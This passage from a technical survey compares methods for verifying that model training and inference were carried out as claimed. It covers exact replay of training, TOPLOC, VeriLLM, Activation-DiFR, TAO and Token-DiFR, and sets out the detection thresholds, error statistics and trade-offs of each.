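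Exact agreement allows the trainer and an auditor to compare hashes instead of full checkpoints. Jia and colleagues had considered this and rejected it because any rounding difference would change the hash. In the 2024 scheme, each side arranges the hashes of its checkpoints in a Merkle tree, where every hash above the bottom level is computed from the ones below it. If the top hashes match, all the checkpoints match. Otherwise, the two sides work down the tree to find the first checkpoint on which they disagree, which takes 10 comparisons for 1,024 checkpoints. A judge then re-runs only the training interval leading up to that checkpoint.

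To obtain identical weights, the trainer and the auditor both compute in a more precise format than the client needs, such as fp64, and round to fp32 after each layer. Rounding removes most differences caused by hardware. But if two GPUs compute values on opposite sides of the midpoint between two fp32 numbers, the values round differently, just as 2.4999 and 2.5001 round to 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way.

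The trainer logs a rounding direction only for values far enough from the rounded number, and the auditor rounds the rest normally. If the auditor copied every direction, it would sometimes round to the wrong number. For example, if the trainer rounds 2.9999 up to 3 and the auditor has 3.0001, copying "up" would give 4.

The team tested the method on an A40, a Titan XP and an RTX 2080 Ti. They trained a 23-million-parameter ResNet-50 from scratch and fine-tuned the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 on Shakespeare. With the method, every pair of GPUs produced identical weights. With ordinary fp32 training, the L2 distance between the weights grew throughout the run. Rounding from fp64 without the log didn't stop the weights from diverging, even though the auditor, when using the log, needed to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step, fewer than one in ten million of those logged. In these tests,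 rounding a few bits more coarsely removed the need for corrections.

The compressed log took about 96 MB per step for ResNet-50 and 20 MB for GPT-2. Srivastava and colleagues compare the GPT-2 figure with the 2.78 GB that proof-of-learning would need to store a checkpoint, which is about 140 times as much. This comparison assumes a checkpoint at every step, and with one every 140 steps the two methods would need about the same space. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

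The log could let a dishonest trainer choose certain rounding directions to its advantage. Srivastava and colleagues expect the effect to be small. In their measurements, differences between GPU types changed the weights and output distributions much less than a different order of training data did. But they leave the question open and did not test training distributed over many GPUs.

### Exact replay of language-model training

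By 2026, exact replay worked for much larger language models. Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens using 48 H100 GPUs. Their software fixes the order of additions within and between GPUs, and keeps the training data in the same order regardless of how many GPUs share the work. An auditor can replay any step on a single NVIDIA GPU, a CPU or an Apple chip and check that every bit matches.

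Training with the reproducible software was 6.8 times slower than with optimised PyTorch on one machine with eight GPUs, and 5.2 times slower on six machines. The gap narrowed partly because PyTorch lost efficiency over a slow network. A bf16 version of the reproducible software was 12 times slower on one machine, so the team trained with 8-bit integers instead. By the end of the run, the training loss differed by about 0.2 from that of a bf16 run in PyTorch. These are the company's own measurements.

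Replaying the whole run would also take about 110 days on eight H100s. Each of the roughly 85,000 steps processes about 4.7 million tokens, which takes nearly two minutes at the reported speed. Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose that many independent auditors each check a few steps.

*ReplayAudit* (2026) applies selective replay to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. In a test with Qwen2.5-14B, replay reproduced all 300 steps exactly, across 60 checkpoint intervals. In a smaller test, a dishonest trainer invented one update without computing a gradient. A public source of randomness selected three of the run's 20 units for replay. The invented update was among them and failed, while the other two matched bit for bit. The draw had only a 15% chance of including the invented update.

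Even exact replay depends on what the trainer has committed to in advance. When *ReplayAudit* removed the part of the record that identifies the starting model, a trainer could swap that model undetected. Without a commitment to the batches, the trainer could use undeclared data.

Some recent designs still accept small differences. Yao and colleagues object that exact replay slows computation and takes extra engineering work, so they set a separate tolerance for each operation. *SciCheck* (2026) checks short stretches of training from a committed checkpoint and batch sequence, with a tolerance for floating-point noise. It does not compare complete runs from different random starting points, because these end with different but equally valid weights.

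## Activations compared in re-run inference

Re-running inference avoids the thousands of weight updates that let noise build up in training. Some noise still accumulates, because rounding errors in each layer carry into the next, and each new token depends on the key-value cache from earlier ones. Activations also take up a lot of space. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) calculate in *TOPLOC* that the last hidden states for 100,000 queries of 4,096 tokens each would fill 6.7 terabytes for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The designer of a check must therefore choose which values the provider keeps, as well as which metric to apply to them.

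### The 128 largest activations

TOPLOC keeps only the 128 largest entries of the last hidden state, once for the prompt and then once every 32 tokens.

1. The provider finds the positions and values of the 128 entries with the largest magnitudes.
2. It encodes them as points on a polynomial. Two points determine a line, and in the same way 128 points determine a polynomial with 128 coefficients. The provider does this in modular integer arithmetic, so the encoding adds no rounding error.
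3. It sends the coefficients and the modulus, which take 258 bytes. The positions and values themselves would take 768 bytes, and the complete hidden states of 32 tokens about 262,000 bytes for Llama 3.1 8B.
4. The verifier runs the prompt and the answer through its own model in one parallel pass, finds its own 128 largest entries and evaluates the polynomial at their positions.
5. For each position, the verifier compares the exponent of its own value with the exponent of the value from the polynomial. If they differ, it counts an exponent mismatch. If they agree, it records the difference between the two mantissas.

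In bf16, the provider passes if at most 38 exponents differ and the mantissa differences have a mean of at most 10 and a median of at most 8. One mantissa step is between 0.4% and 0.8% of the number, so a mean of 10 allows average errors of roughly 4–8% in the entries whose exponents match.

The polynomial returns the provider's value only at positions that were on the provider's list. At other positions it returns an essentially arbitrary number, whose exponent will rarely match. The mismatch count therefore includes both entries that entered or left the list between the two runs and values that crossed a power of two.

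### Why large entries agree better

The largest entries are more reliable to compare because exponents and mantissas measure error relative to the size of the number. Small entries have larger relative errors, even though outliers have the largest absolute rounding errors. Ong and colleagues compared exponents at the 2,048th generated token of 2,000 answers from Llama 3.1 8B, whose hidden states have 4,096 entries.

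| Largest entries compared | Exponents that differ | Share | Exponents off by 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1,027 | 0.8% | 0 |
| 128 | 1,307 | 0.5% | 1 |
| 512 | 21,276 | 2.1% | 1 |
| 2,048 | 98,917 | 2.4% | 6 |
| 4,096 (all) | 696,845 | 8.5% | 16,071 |

Subtracting the fourth row from the fifth gives a mismatch rate of 14.6% in the smaller half of the entries, six times the rate in the larger half. The smaller half also contains nearly all the exponents that are off by 100 or more. These errors occur when cancellation leaves an exact zero in one run and a small remainder in the other. The exponent field is 0 for zero and between 117 and 126 for numbers between 0.001 and 1.

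Among the 128 largest entries, fewer than one exponent per answer differed on average. Changes to the list itself were more common. Totals from a second count, which excludes entries on only one run's list, imply that about three of the 128 positions changed per answer. A longer list reduces the share of positions that change, because only entries near the cut-off can enter or leave, but it also includes smaller and less reliable entries.

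### How far apart honest and edited runs were

To measure how much activations vary when the provider is honest, Ong and colleagues generated 512 tokens for each of 400 prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, INTELLECT-1 and Gemma 2 9B. The provider and verifier each used an A100, one RTX 4090 or two RTX 4090s. In further runs, they combined three attention kernels. They also tested dishonest changes by either swapping the model or adding a hidden instruction to the prompt. The verifier ran the original prompt, so the instruction affected only the provider's activations.

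| Runs | Exponent mismatches out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Honest, across GPU set-ups | at most 20 |
| Honest, across attention kernels | at most 28 |
| Threshold | 38 |
| Hidden instruction to praise tacos | at least 67 |
| Hidden instruction to avoid homelessness and poverty | at least 74 |
| Hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | at least 95 |
| Different model | at least 125 |

The separation is 67 / 28 = 2.4 for the mildest prompt edit and 125 / 28 = 4.5 for the model swaps. Honest runs also stayed within the mantissa limits, with a highest mean of 6.3 steps and a highest median of 4. A mean of 6.3 steps is a relative error of about 2.5–5%, similar to the 1–5% shift that Cankaya measured after a software update.

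Using the same kernel on both sides does not remove the noise, because the provider still generates tokens one at a time while the verifier processes them in parallel. One of the two kernel combinations that reached 28 mismatches had matching kernels. Mantissa differences also grew moderately with answer length, as later tokens relied on more cached values.

The model swaps were a very easy test, because almost any metric would have detected them. The two lists never shared more than 6 of their 128 positions, and two random lists from a vector of 4,096 entries would share 4 on average. The swapped model's hidden state was therefore essentially unrelated to the correct one.

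Ong and colleagues report 100% accuracy, but they chose the thresholds after looking at these honest runs, so the absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it would be on new hardware or prompts. They also warn that a customer could make an honest provider fail the check by searching for prompts that cause unusually many cancellations.

### When every exponent matches

The mantissas matter most when a provider promises fp32 but computes in bf16. The verifier appends 16 zero bits to each bf16 value to compare it with the fp32 value. In this test, some lists matched in all 128 positions and all 128 exponents, so the exponent count could not distinguish bf16 from fp32 for those lists.

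The mean mantissa difference between two fp32 runs was at most 180 steps, below the fp32 threshold of 256. When the provider used bf16, the mean difference was at least 27,892 steps, about 155 times the fp32 maximum. One bf16 step equals 65,536 fp32 steps, so a difference of 27,892 is less than half a bf16 step. A verifier who rounds both values to bf16 before comparing them therefore loses most of the evidence.

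In the tests, a bf16 verifier accepted both fp32 and bf16 providers. Accepting the fp32 provider does no harm if the specification requires bf16, since the provider used more precision than it promised. If the specification requires fp32, the verifier has to run the check in fp32.

The claim of perfect accuracy in detecting precision changes applies only to this pair of formats. In preliminary experiments with fp8, the margin between fp8 and bf16 was small, and Ong and colleagues think reliable detection might require using the same device and attention kernel for both runs. They did not test compression of the key-value cache. They also expect small prompt changes and slight fine-tuning to be much harder to detect than the edits they tested. Karvonen and colleagues likewise report that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models does not work for small deviations such as quantization.

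### An Apple chip and an NVIDIA GPU

The honest runs in the TOPLOC tests all used NVIDIA GPUs, whereas *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared hidden states from an Apple M4 and an NVIDIA RTX 5090. Its protocol is for decentralised networks in which several machines each run a block of the model's layers. The provider's machines record the hidden states that pass between blocks. A verifier takes the recorded input of one block, recomputes that block for the whole text in parallel, and compares the output with the recorded one. As with checkpoints in proof-of-learning, starting from the recorded input keeps noise in one block from affecting the comparison of the next.

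The verifier accepts a block's output if it meets four conditions:

- The exponents differ in fewer than 5% of entries.
- Among entries with equal exponents, more than 80% have small differences.
- Among entries with different exponents, more than 75% have large mantissa differences.
- The mean difference, with positive and negative values cancelling, lies between −0.01 and 0.01.

The third condition requires large differences. This probably works because an honest exponent mismatch usually involves two close numbers on either side of a power of two, such as 1,020 and 1,024 in bf16, whose mantissas are far apart. A second, somewhat looser set of limits applies to a small sample of entries that a blockchain program checks. It allows 8% of exponents to differ and a mean difference of up to 0.02 in either direction.

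The honest test ran Qwen2.5-7B on both devices. In the edited test, the RTX 5090 ran a version quantized with AWQ, a method that stores weights in 4 bits, and the M4 checked it with the full model. The percentages in the table are calculated from the published counts, and differences below 0.2 count as small.

| Entries compared | Different exponents, honest | Different exponents, quantized | Small differences, honest | Small differences, quantized | Mean difference, honest | Mean difference, quantized |
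|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.7% | 18.8% | 79% | 25% | 0.009 | −0.022 |
| 256 | 3.5% | 16.4% | 81% | 25% | 0.006 | 0.021 |
| 1,024 | 2.9% | 16.6% | 81% | 24% | 0.003 | −0.019 |
| 3,584 | 0.03% | 16.6% | over 99.9% | 24% | 0.002 | 0.014 |

Across all rows, the separation is 3.5 for the share of different exponents and 1.6 for the size of the mean difference. The mean is the weaker metric because large positive and negative errors can cancel. For the quantized model, the mean difference changes sign from row to row. In the last two rows, the model would pass the looser limit of 0.02 on this metric, but it would still be detectable from the share of different exponents.

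Some honest runs could fail these conditions. With 64 entries, 79% of the differences are small, which would narrowly fail the second condition if it uses the same cut-off as the table. With 3,584 entries, only one exponent differed, and that entry had a small difference. The share of large differences among the mismatches was therefore zero, so the most accurate run in the table would fail the third condition, read literally. A verifier could avoid this by applying the third condition only when there are enough mismatches for a percentage to be meaningful.

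The rows also can't be successive samples from one pair of hidden states, because 191 entries with equal exponents had large differences in the 1,024-entry sample, but only one did in the 3,584-entry sample. The very low honest noise in the last row may therefore come from a different layer or token, so it is not good evidence that larger samples reduce noise.

In a broader test, Wang and colleagues report that the four conditions detected 99.85% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.9% of honest runs. The attacks included verifiers who submitted made-up results without doing any computation, so the figure doesn't measure how well the check detects quantization alone. In a separate test with 8-bit weights and activations, the detection rate exceeded 99.9%.

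Adjusting the limits did not remove the false alarms. Allowing only 2% of exponents to differ raised the false positive rate to 5.2%. Allowing 10% lowered it to 1.4% but raised the share of missed attacks from 0.15% to 0.41%. No tested setting brought the false positive rate below 1.1%, which is far above the 0.1% that the protocol's security analysis gives as an example of an acceptable failure rate for honest runs.

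### Why a random projection preserves distance

TOPLOC discards 3,968 of the 4,096 entries in each hidden state. Activation-DiFR, from Karvonen and colleagues, also sends only a few numbers per token, but every entry contributes to each of them. The provider and verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix P, with k rows and D columns, where D is the length of the activation vector. The rows have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. If the provider's activations are a and the verifier's are b, the provider sends Pa, and the verifier computes the L2 distance

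‖Pa − Pb‖ = ‖P(a − b)‖ = ‖Pe‖, where e = a − b

So the distance between the two short vectors is the length of the projected error. Each row of P points in a random direction, and the squared component of e along a random direction averages ‖e‖² / D. Adding up the k rows gives

average of ‖Pe‖² = (k / D) × ‖e‖²

With D = 4,096 and k = 32, the projected error is typically about 9% as long as the full error. This factor is the same for honest and edited runs, so on average it does not change the ratio between their errors.

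A single projection can over- or underestimate the length by chance. When D is much larger than k, the squared length typically deviates from its average by a fraction of about √(2/k). The error in the length itself is about half that, or 12% for k = 32 and 25% for k = 8. These figures hardly depend on D, so a longer activation vector doesn't require a longer message. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees more generally that random projections approximately preserve the distances between vectors.

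A projection with k = 32 will nearly always preserve a threefold gap between honest noise and an edit. A 20% gap could disappear at a single token, and the verifier would then have to average over many tokens to detect it.

### The DiFR experiments

Karvonen and colleagues used one experimental design for Activation-DiFR and for Token-DiFR, which scores the sampled tokens. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only some of its parameters. Each model answered 2,000 prompts with up to 512 tokens under nine configurations:

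- The reference ran in bf16 on an H200 GPU with the inference engine vLLM, at temperature 1.
- Four honest variants used four H200s in parallel, one A100, four A100s in parallel, or an H200 with Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM.
- Four edited versions ran on one H200 each, with 4-bit weights, an 8-bit key-value cache, a temperature of 1.1 or the wrong random seed.

The paper reports a total of about a million tokens per configuration, although its tables of token scores list only about 0.4 to 0.8 million. The verifier ran every answer through the reference configuration. The detector was fitted on half of the tokens and tested on the other half. It clipped extreme scores, averaged the scores of randomly chosen tokens and separated honest averages from edited ones.

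The main analysis pools the honest configurations, except that for Qwen3-30B-A3B it leaves out the Hugging Face runs because their token scores differed from the reference about as much as those from runs with the 8-bit cache. Including the Hugging Face runs would have widened the honest range and probably made the 8-bit cache harder to detect. Choosing which runs count as honest therefore affects the results before anyone sets a threshold.

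The table shows how well Activation-DiFR detected three edits to Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. The first number is the ordinary AUC. The number in brackets is the AUC restricted to false positive rates below 1%, on the same scale.

| Tokens averaged | 4-bit weights | 8-bit key-value cache | Wrong seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.991 (0.666) | 0.921 (0.512) | 0.848 (0.508) |
| 2 | 1.000 (0.985) | 0.951 (0.571) | 0.858 (0.507) |
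| 4 | 1.000 (1.000) | 0.984 (0.700) | 0.866 (0.507) |
| 8 | 1.000 (1.000) | 0.998 (0.929) | 0.869 (0.507) |
| 16 | 1.000 (1.000) | 1.000 (0.998) | 0.867 (0.506) |

The headline result is an ordinary AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights after two tokens. When few false alarms are allowed, the detector needs four tokens for the weights and about 16 for the cache.

A wrong seed does not affect the activations for a given text, so the last column should show no detection, but the ordinary AUC is about 0.85. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a classifier can pick up hardware differences, because the honest pool mixes several set-ups while each edited configuration uses only one. This probably explains the 0.85, and it could also account for part of the 0.921 for the 8-bit cache at one token. The restricted AUC for the wrong seed is close to 0.5, as it should be, so the restricted AUCs, shown in brackets,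 are more reliable.

Choosing tokens at random may also make detection look easier than it would be for a single answer, because sixteen random tokens can come from sixteen different answers. Consecutive tokens in one answer share most of their cache and probably provide less independent evidence.

These AUCs don't measure the separation directly. A perfect AUC shows only that the separation exceeds 1 in the test batches, and an AUC that rounds to 1.000 is possible even with a few overlaps.

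### How much data each fingerprint needs

Karvonen and colleagues also compared Activation-DiFR with TOPLOC on the same task, detecting an 8-bit key-value cache within a window of 32 tokens. For each method, they varied the amount of data per token and the number of tokens with data, and looked for the combination that reached a given AUC with the fewest bytes per token, at false positive rates below 1%. The table lists these minimum sizes.

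| Target AUC | Llama 3.1 8B, same GPU: Activation-DiFR | Llama 3.1 8B, same GPU: TOPLOC | Qwen3-30B-A3B, same GPU: Activation-DiFR | Qwen3-30B-A3B, same GPU: TOPLOC | Qwen3-30B-A3B, A100 checked on H200: Activation-DiFR | Qwen3-30B-A3B, A100 checked on H200: TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.125 | 0.219 | 0.156 | 0.312 | 1.438 | 7.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.219 | 0.406 | 0.219 | 0.438 | 2 | 14.5 |
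| 0.999 | 0.312 | 0.625 | 0.281 | 0.562 | 7.25 | 32 |
| 0.9999 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 30 | 54 |

Activation-DiFR needed less data than TOPLOC in every case. In the hardest setting, where the provider used an A100 and the verifier an H200, it reached an AUC of 0.999 with 7.25 bytes per token, compared with 32 bytes for TOPLOC. This may be because rounding the cache to 8 bits causes small errors throughout the hidden state, and Activation-DiFR's random projection includes all of them, while TOPLOC's list of the largest entries misses most.

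Karvonen and colleagues modified TOPLOC for this comparison. They counted one byte for every number sent, tried lists of up to 64 entries, and replaced the fixed thresholds with a fitted detector. The published version sends 128 two-byte coefficients every 32 tokens, or about 8 bytes per token. The table therefore compares two ways of compressing activations, and it doesn't show how often the published TOPLOC check would detect an 8-bit cache.

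The amount of data needed depended more on whether the GPUs matched than on the choice of method. To reach an AUC of 0.999 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, Activation-DiFR needed 26 times as much data when the GPUs differed as when they matched. On the mismatched GPUs, TOPLOC needed 4.4 times as much data as Activation-DiFR. A verifier with access to the provider's type of GPU would gain more from using that type than from switching metrics.

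### A limit for every percentile

Activation-DiFR reduces each token's error to a single length. TAO, from Yao and colleagues, instead keeps a description of how the errors are distributed over the entries, separately for each operation in the network, such as a matrix product or a softmax. It uses fp32. The tolerances come from a calibration before any checks take place:

1. Run a set of sample inputs (50 per model in the experiments) on several types of GPU.
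2. For each operation and each pair of GPUs, calculate the absolute and the relative error of every entry. The relative error has a small constant added to the denominator.
3. Record 22 percentiles of each kind of error, from the 1st to the 100th, which is the largest error.
4. For each percentile, keep the highest value across all inputs and pairs of GPUs.
5. Multiply all these values by three.

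Each operation then has 44 limits. Yao and colleagues chose percentiles instead of a separate limit for every entry because tensor shapes change with the input.

Checking several percentiles of the error can catch edits that a single percentile would miss. Suppose the median honest error is 0.000001 and the largest is 0.0001, and the limits are three times these values, 0.000003 and 0.0003. Shifting every entry by 0.00001 would exceed the limit for the median but stay below the limit for the largest error. Changing one entry by 0.01 would barely affect the median but would exceed the limit for the largest error.

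Changes to fewer than 1% of the entries appear almost only in the 100th percentile. Noise from honest runs can also raise the limit for this percentile more easily than any other, since one outlier or value near zero in the calibration runs can set it. Yao and colleagues report that their profiles were stable as they added inputs, but they give figures only for the 30th, 50th and 70th percentiles.

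If a verifier and a provider disagree about a result, they can divide the network into parts, find the first part whose output exceeds its limits, and divide that part again until one operation remains. Both sides then agree on the inputs to this operation, so errors from earlier layers don't affect the comparison.

The experiments covered an image classifier (ResNet-152) and two language models (BERT-large and Qwen3-8B). Mean differences between GPUs were typically around 0.000001 to 0.00001 and did not grow systematically with depth. None of 1,000 honest inputs raised a false alarm, even without the threefold widening. If the trials were independent, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence. Perturbations fitted to the tolerance failed against the percentile profiles but sometimes passed elementwise worst-case bounds.

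These tests used small, targeted perturbations and did not include quantized or substituted models, which Yao and colleagues expect to deviate far beyond even the worst-case bounds. The tests therefore did not measure separation for the edits that the other designs tried to detect.

### What each design leaves out

The four designs treat unusual entries quite differently.

| Design | What the verifier compares | Effect of outliers | Effect of entries near zero |
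|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | exponents and mantissas of the 128 largest entries | each counts as one entry out of 128 | none, since they are not on the list |
| VeriLLM | exponents, mantissas and the mean difference | one entry each in the exponent count, but they can dominate the mean | they can cause exponent mismatches, up to the 5% allowed |
| Activation-DiFR | L2 length of the projected error | they can dominate the distance | almost none |
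| TAO | percentiles of absolute and relative error | mainly the highest percentiles of absolute error | mainly the highest percentiles of relative error |

In the earlier example with one outlier, an honest run rounded an entry of 1,000 to 1,004, and an edit changed four of the other 4,095 entries from 1 to −1.

TOPLOC would probably miss the edit. Most of the ordinary entries are not on its list, and the published pseudocode compares exponents and mantissas but not signs, so 1 and −1 would count as equal. The edit would also pass VeriLLM's conditions, because only 0.1% of the entries have large differences and the mean difference is about −0.002. Activation-DiFR could not distinguish the two runs, since both errors have an L2 norm of 4.

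TAO's limits would catch the edit through the relative error. The largest honest relative error is 0.4%, so the limit is 1.2%, and each sign flip has a relative error of 200%. However, if an entry had also changed from 0.00001 to 0 during calibration, the largest relative error would have been 100% and the limit 300%. The largest absolute error of 4 gives a limit of 12, so the edit would then pass both tests. The problem is much less severe in fp32, which TAO uses, because its rounding steps are much finer.

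A failure on four entries matters less for edits that a provider has an economic reason to make, because quantizing a model or swapping it for a smaller one changes nearly every activation. All the designs tested on such edits detected at least some of them. The choice of design matters more for milder edits, such as an 8-bit cache, whose errors are close in size to the noise between honest runs. Of the four designs, Activation-DiFR has the best evidence for detecting these milder edits.

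The accuracies reported for TOPLOC, VeriLLM, Activation-DiFR and TAO don't show which design is best, because the tests differed in difficulty. TOPLOC's 100% is for detecting hidden instructions, unrelated models and the difference between bf16 and fp32. VeriLLM's 99.85% includes tests with made-up results, and Activation-DiFR's AUC above 0.999 is for detecting 4-bit weights. TAO had no false alarms in fp32, where honest runs differ far less than in the bf16 used for most of the TOPLOC and DiFR tests.

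The figures also describe different kinds of decision. A TOPLOC decision is based on one list of 128 entries, an Activation-DiFR decision on an average over several tokens, and a TAO decision on a whole run of the network. Repeated checks increase the chance of rejecting an honest answer. If VeriLLM's 1.9% false positive rate applies to a single comparison, a verifier that makes ten independent comparisons per answer and rejects the answer if any of them fails would reject about 17% of honest answers. Of these four teams, only Karvonen and colleagues have run two of the designs on the same data, and they developed one of the two.

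## Logits and tokens compared in re-run inference

Activation checks need extra data from the provider, but the customer already has the tokens. A verifier that re-runs the model can compare those tokens with its own logits. Token-DiFR, from Karvonen and colleagues, does this, and most of its power comes from a random seed that the provider and the verifier share.

### How Token-DiFR scores a token

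Most inference engines add random numbers from the Gumbel distribution to the logits, so that the engine picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. The seed determines these numbers, so a verifier who knows the seed can reproduce them.

1. The provider generates an answer with the agreed seed and sends the tokens.
2. The verifier runs the prompt and the answer through its own model in one parallel pass, which gives it logits for every position.
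3. It regenerates the Gumbel noise from the seed, multiplies it by the temperature and adds it to its logits.
4. The token with the largest sum is the verifier's choice.
5. The score is the sum for the verifier's choice minus the sum for the token that the provider claimed. If they are the same token, the score is 0.
6. The verifier cuts any score above a fixed maximum down to that maximum and averages the scores of many tokens.

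In the invented example below, the temperature is 1 and the model has three tokens.

| Token | Verifier's logit | Shared noise | Sum | Score if claimed | Cross-entropy if claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.4 | 20.4 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| B | 19.25 | 1.3 | 20.55 | 0 | 1.19 |
| C | 17.5 | 0.9 | 18.4 | 2.15 | 2.94 |

The verifier expects B. Suppose an honest provider's logit for A is one bf16 step higher (20.125) and its logit for B is one step lower (19.125). With the noise added, the sums are 20.525 for A and 20.425 for B, so the provider claims A and scores 0.15. A provider with a different model might claim C and score 2.15, or 1 if the verifier clips scores at 1. Cross-entropy doesn't include the noise, so it ranks A above B even though B is the correct token for this seed.

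The scores need clipping because some are infinite. In the experiments, the sampler kept only the 50 most likely tokens, then narrowed these to the smallest set that held 95% of the probability. If the provider claims a token that the verifier's sampler has removed, the verifier treats that token's sum as minus infinity.

At temperature zero there is no noise, so the score is the verifier's highest logit minus the claimed token's logit. The verifier then needs no seed and, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, no cooperation from the provider. With a shared seed, the verifier can later check any logged request at any temperature.

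For engines that use other sampling procedures, the verifier can add small random errors to its logits, run the provider's procedure about 1,000 times and count how often the claimed token comes out. Karvonen and colleagues found that this simulation often worked nearly as well as an exact formula. They did not test speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them.

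### How often honest tokens differ

In most of the honest runs, at least 98% of tokens matched the verifier's choice. The share was about 99% for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on every set-up. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it ranged from 95% with Hugging Face's software to 99.9% when both sides used the same H200 set-up. Where tokens differ, there are usually only two or three candidates.

Greedy decoding gives similar figures. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) measured how often a larger batch changes a token. They ran five models in bf16 and compared each request with a reference that does not depend on the batch, stopping the count at the first difference in each answer. Between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens flipped on two mathematics benchmarks and one coding benchmark.

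For the four ordinary chat models, the reference's token was always among the top three in the batched run, and among the top two in at least 94% of cases. For the fifth model, trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, about 10% of flips involved a token outside the top 50. With the sampling filters from the DiFR experiments, such a token would have an infinite score in an honest run.

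MarginGate recomputes a token with slower, deterministic kernels only if the logit margin is below a threshold. Chu and colleagues doubled the threshold until every answer to a set of mathematics problems matched the reference. They also measured the largest logit change on a calibration set. In theory, twice that change is a safe threshold.

| Model | Tokens that flipped | Twice the largest logit change | Threshold needed | Tokens below the threshold |
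|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.36% | 1.03 | 1 | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48% | 1.81 | 4 | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.67% | 8.42 | 8 | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.47% | 2.26 | 4 | 15.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 1.16% | 7.75 | 16 | 49.5% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, 1.7% of answers still differed at a threshold of 2, which is above the supposedly safe value of 1.81. Some logits probably changed more than any in the calibration set. A verifier would likewise be wrong to treat the largest honest error in a sample as a hard limit.

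The flips at large margins are rare, as 97.5% of the Llama 3.1 8B answers already matched with a threshold of 0.5. Still, Khan and R saw no first difference at a margin above 0.375 in a small Qwen model, so how suspicious a mismatch at a margin of 3 should look depends on the model.

Chu and colleagues also tracked the key-value cache. Its distance from the reference stayed flat until the first flip, then jumped by a factor of at least 12. Noise in these runs did not build up from token to token, which supports scoring a fixed sequence. However, all the runs were honest, so the study measures the noise but not how well margins separate it from edits.

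### How many tokens Token-DiFR needs

Most tokens still match when the provider has changed the model, so they give no evidence of the change. In the DiFR experiments, 96–97% of tokens matched with an 8-bit key-value cache, and 92–93% matched with 4-bit weights. The verifier has to average over many tokens to detect the change.

The table gives the AUC for Qwen3-30B-A3B, with the honest runs pooled over vLLM set-ups on A100 and H200 GPUs. The number in brackets is the AUC restricted to false positive rates below 1%.

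| Tokens averaged | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit key-value cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 (0.998) | 0.978 (0.792) | 0.832 (0.537) | 0.528 (0.499) |
| 300 | 1.000 (1.000) | 0.999 (0.977) | 0.922 (0.587) | 0.556 (0.498) |
| 1,000 | 1.000 (1.000) | 1.000 (1.000) | 0.979 (0.718) | 0.624 (0.498) |
| 3,000 | 1.000 (1.000) | 1.000 (1.000) | 0.998 (0.930) | 0.702 (0.498) |
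| 10,000 | 1.000 (1.000) | 1.000 (1.000) | 1.000 (1.000) | 0.769 (0.498) |

The headline claim is an ordinary AUC above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit weights within 300 tokens. If the verifier can tolerate only a few false alarms, the restricted AUC is more relevant, and it is 0.977 at 300 tokens and 1.000 at 1,000. Karvonen and colleagues report that detecting an 8-bit cache takes about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-30B-A3B on mixed hardware can need more, since its restricted AUC is still 0.930 at 3,000 tokens. Activation-DiFR needed about 16 tokens to detect the 8-bit cache on that model.

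A check on thousands of tokens usually covers many answers, so it can show that a provider has been using the wrong configuration but not which answers were affected. Quantizing the model for only one customer in ten would also be harder to detect, because most of the tokens checked would come from the correct configuration.

### Why the clipping point matters

Token-DiFR scores have a long tail. In the honest Llama 3.1 8B run on an H200, 99% of scores were zero when rounded to two decimals and 99.9% were at most 0.12, but one in 100,000 exceeded 4.28. A few such scores can dominate an average. Karvonen and colleagues tried clipping scores at several percentiles of the honest scores and found that a good choice of percentile could cut the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five.

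Clipping scores can reduce the number of tokens a verifier needs to detect a quantized model. Suppose that in honest runs one token in 1,000 scores 4 and the rest score 0. A quantized model adds small errors that make another one in 100 tokens score 0.5, which raises the average by 0.005. The rare scores of 4 make the average so noisy that the verifier needs about 6,600 tokens before this rise equals three standard errors. If the verifier clips scores at 0.5, the rise is still 0.005 but the noise falls, and about 980 tokens are enough.

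Clipping hurts when the edit, rather than honest noise, causes the rare large scores. For example, honest noise might give one token in 100 a score of 0.5, while a software bug gives another one in 1,000 a score of 4.

| Edit | Tokens needed without clipping | Tokens needed with clipping at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Many small errors | 6,600 | 980 |
| A few large errors | 10,400 | 97,900 |

In the experiments, clipping at the 99.9th percentile generally worked well for quantization, but clipping at the 99.999th percentile worked better for rare bugs. Since no single maximum suits every edit, a verifier could average the same scores several times, using a different maximum each time.

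One simulated bug made the sampler ignore the logits for 1% of tokens and pick one of the two most likely tokens at random. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the ordinary clipped average could not distinguish this bug from honest noise. When Karvonen and colleagues set all scores below the 99.99th percentile to zero and averaged the rest, the restricted AUC reached 1.0 with 10,000 tokens.

### A temperature change hidden by honest hardware

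Token-DiFR detected when sampling used a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 on both 8-billion-parameter models, but not on Qwen3-30B-A3B with mixed hardware, where its restricted AUC was still at chance with 10,000 tokens.

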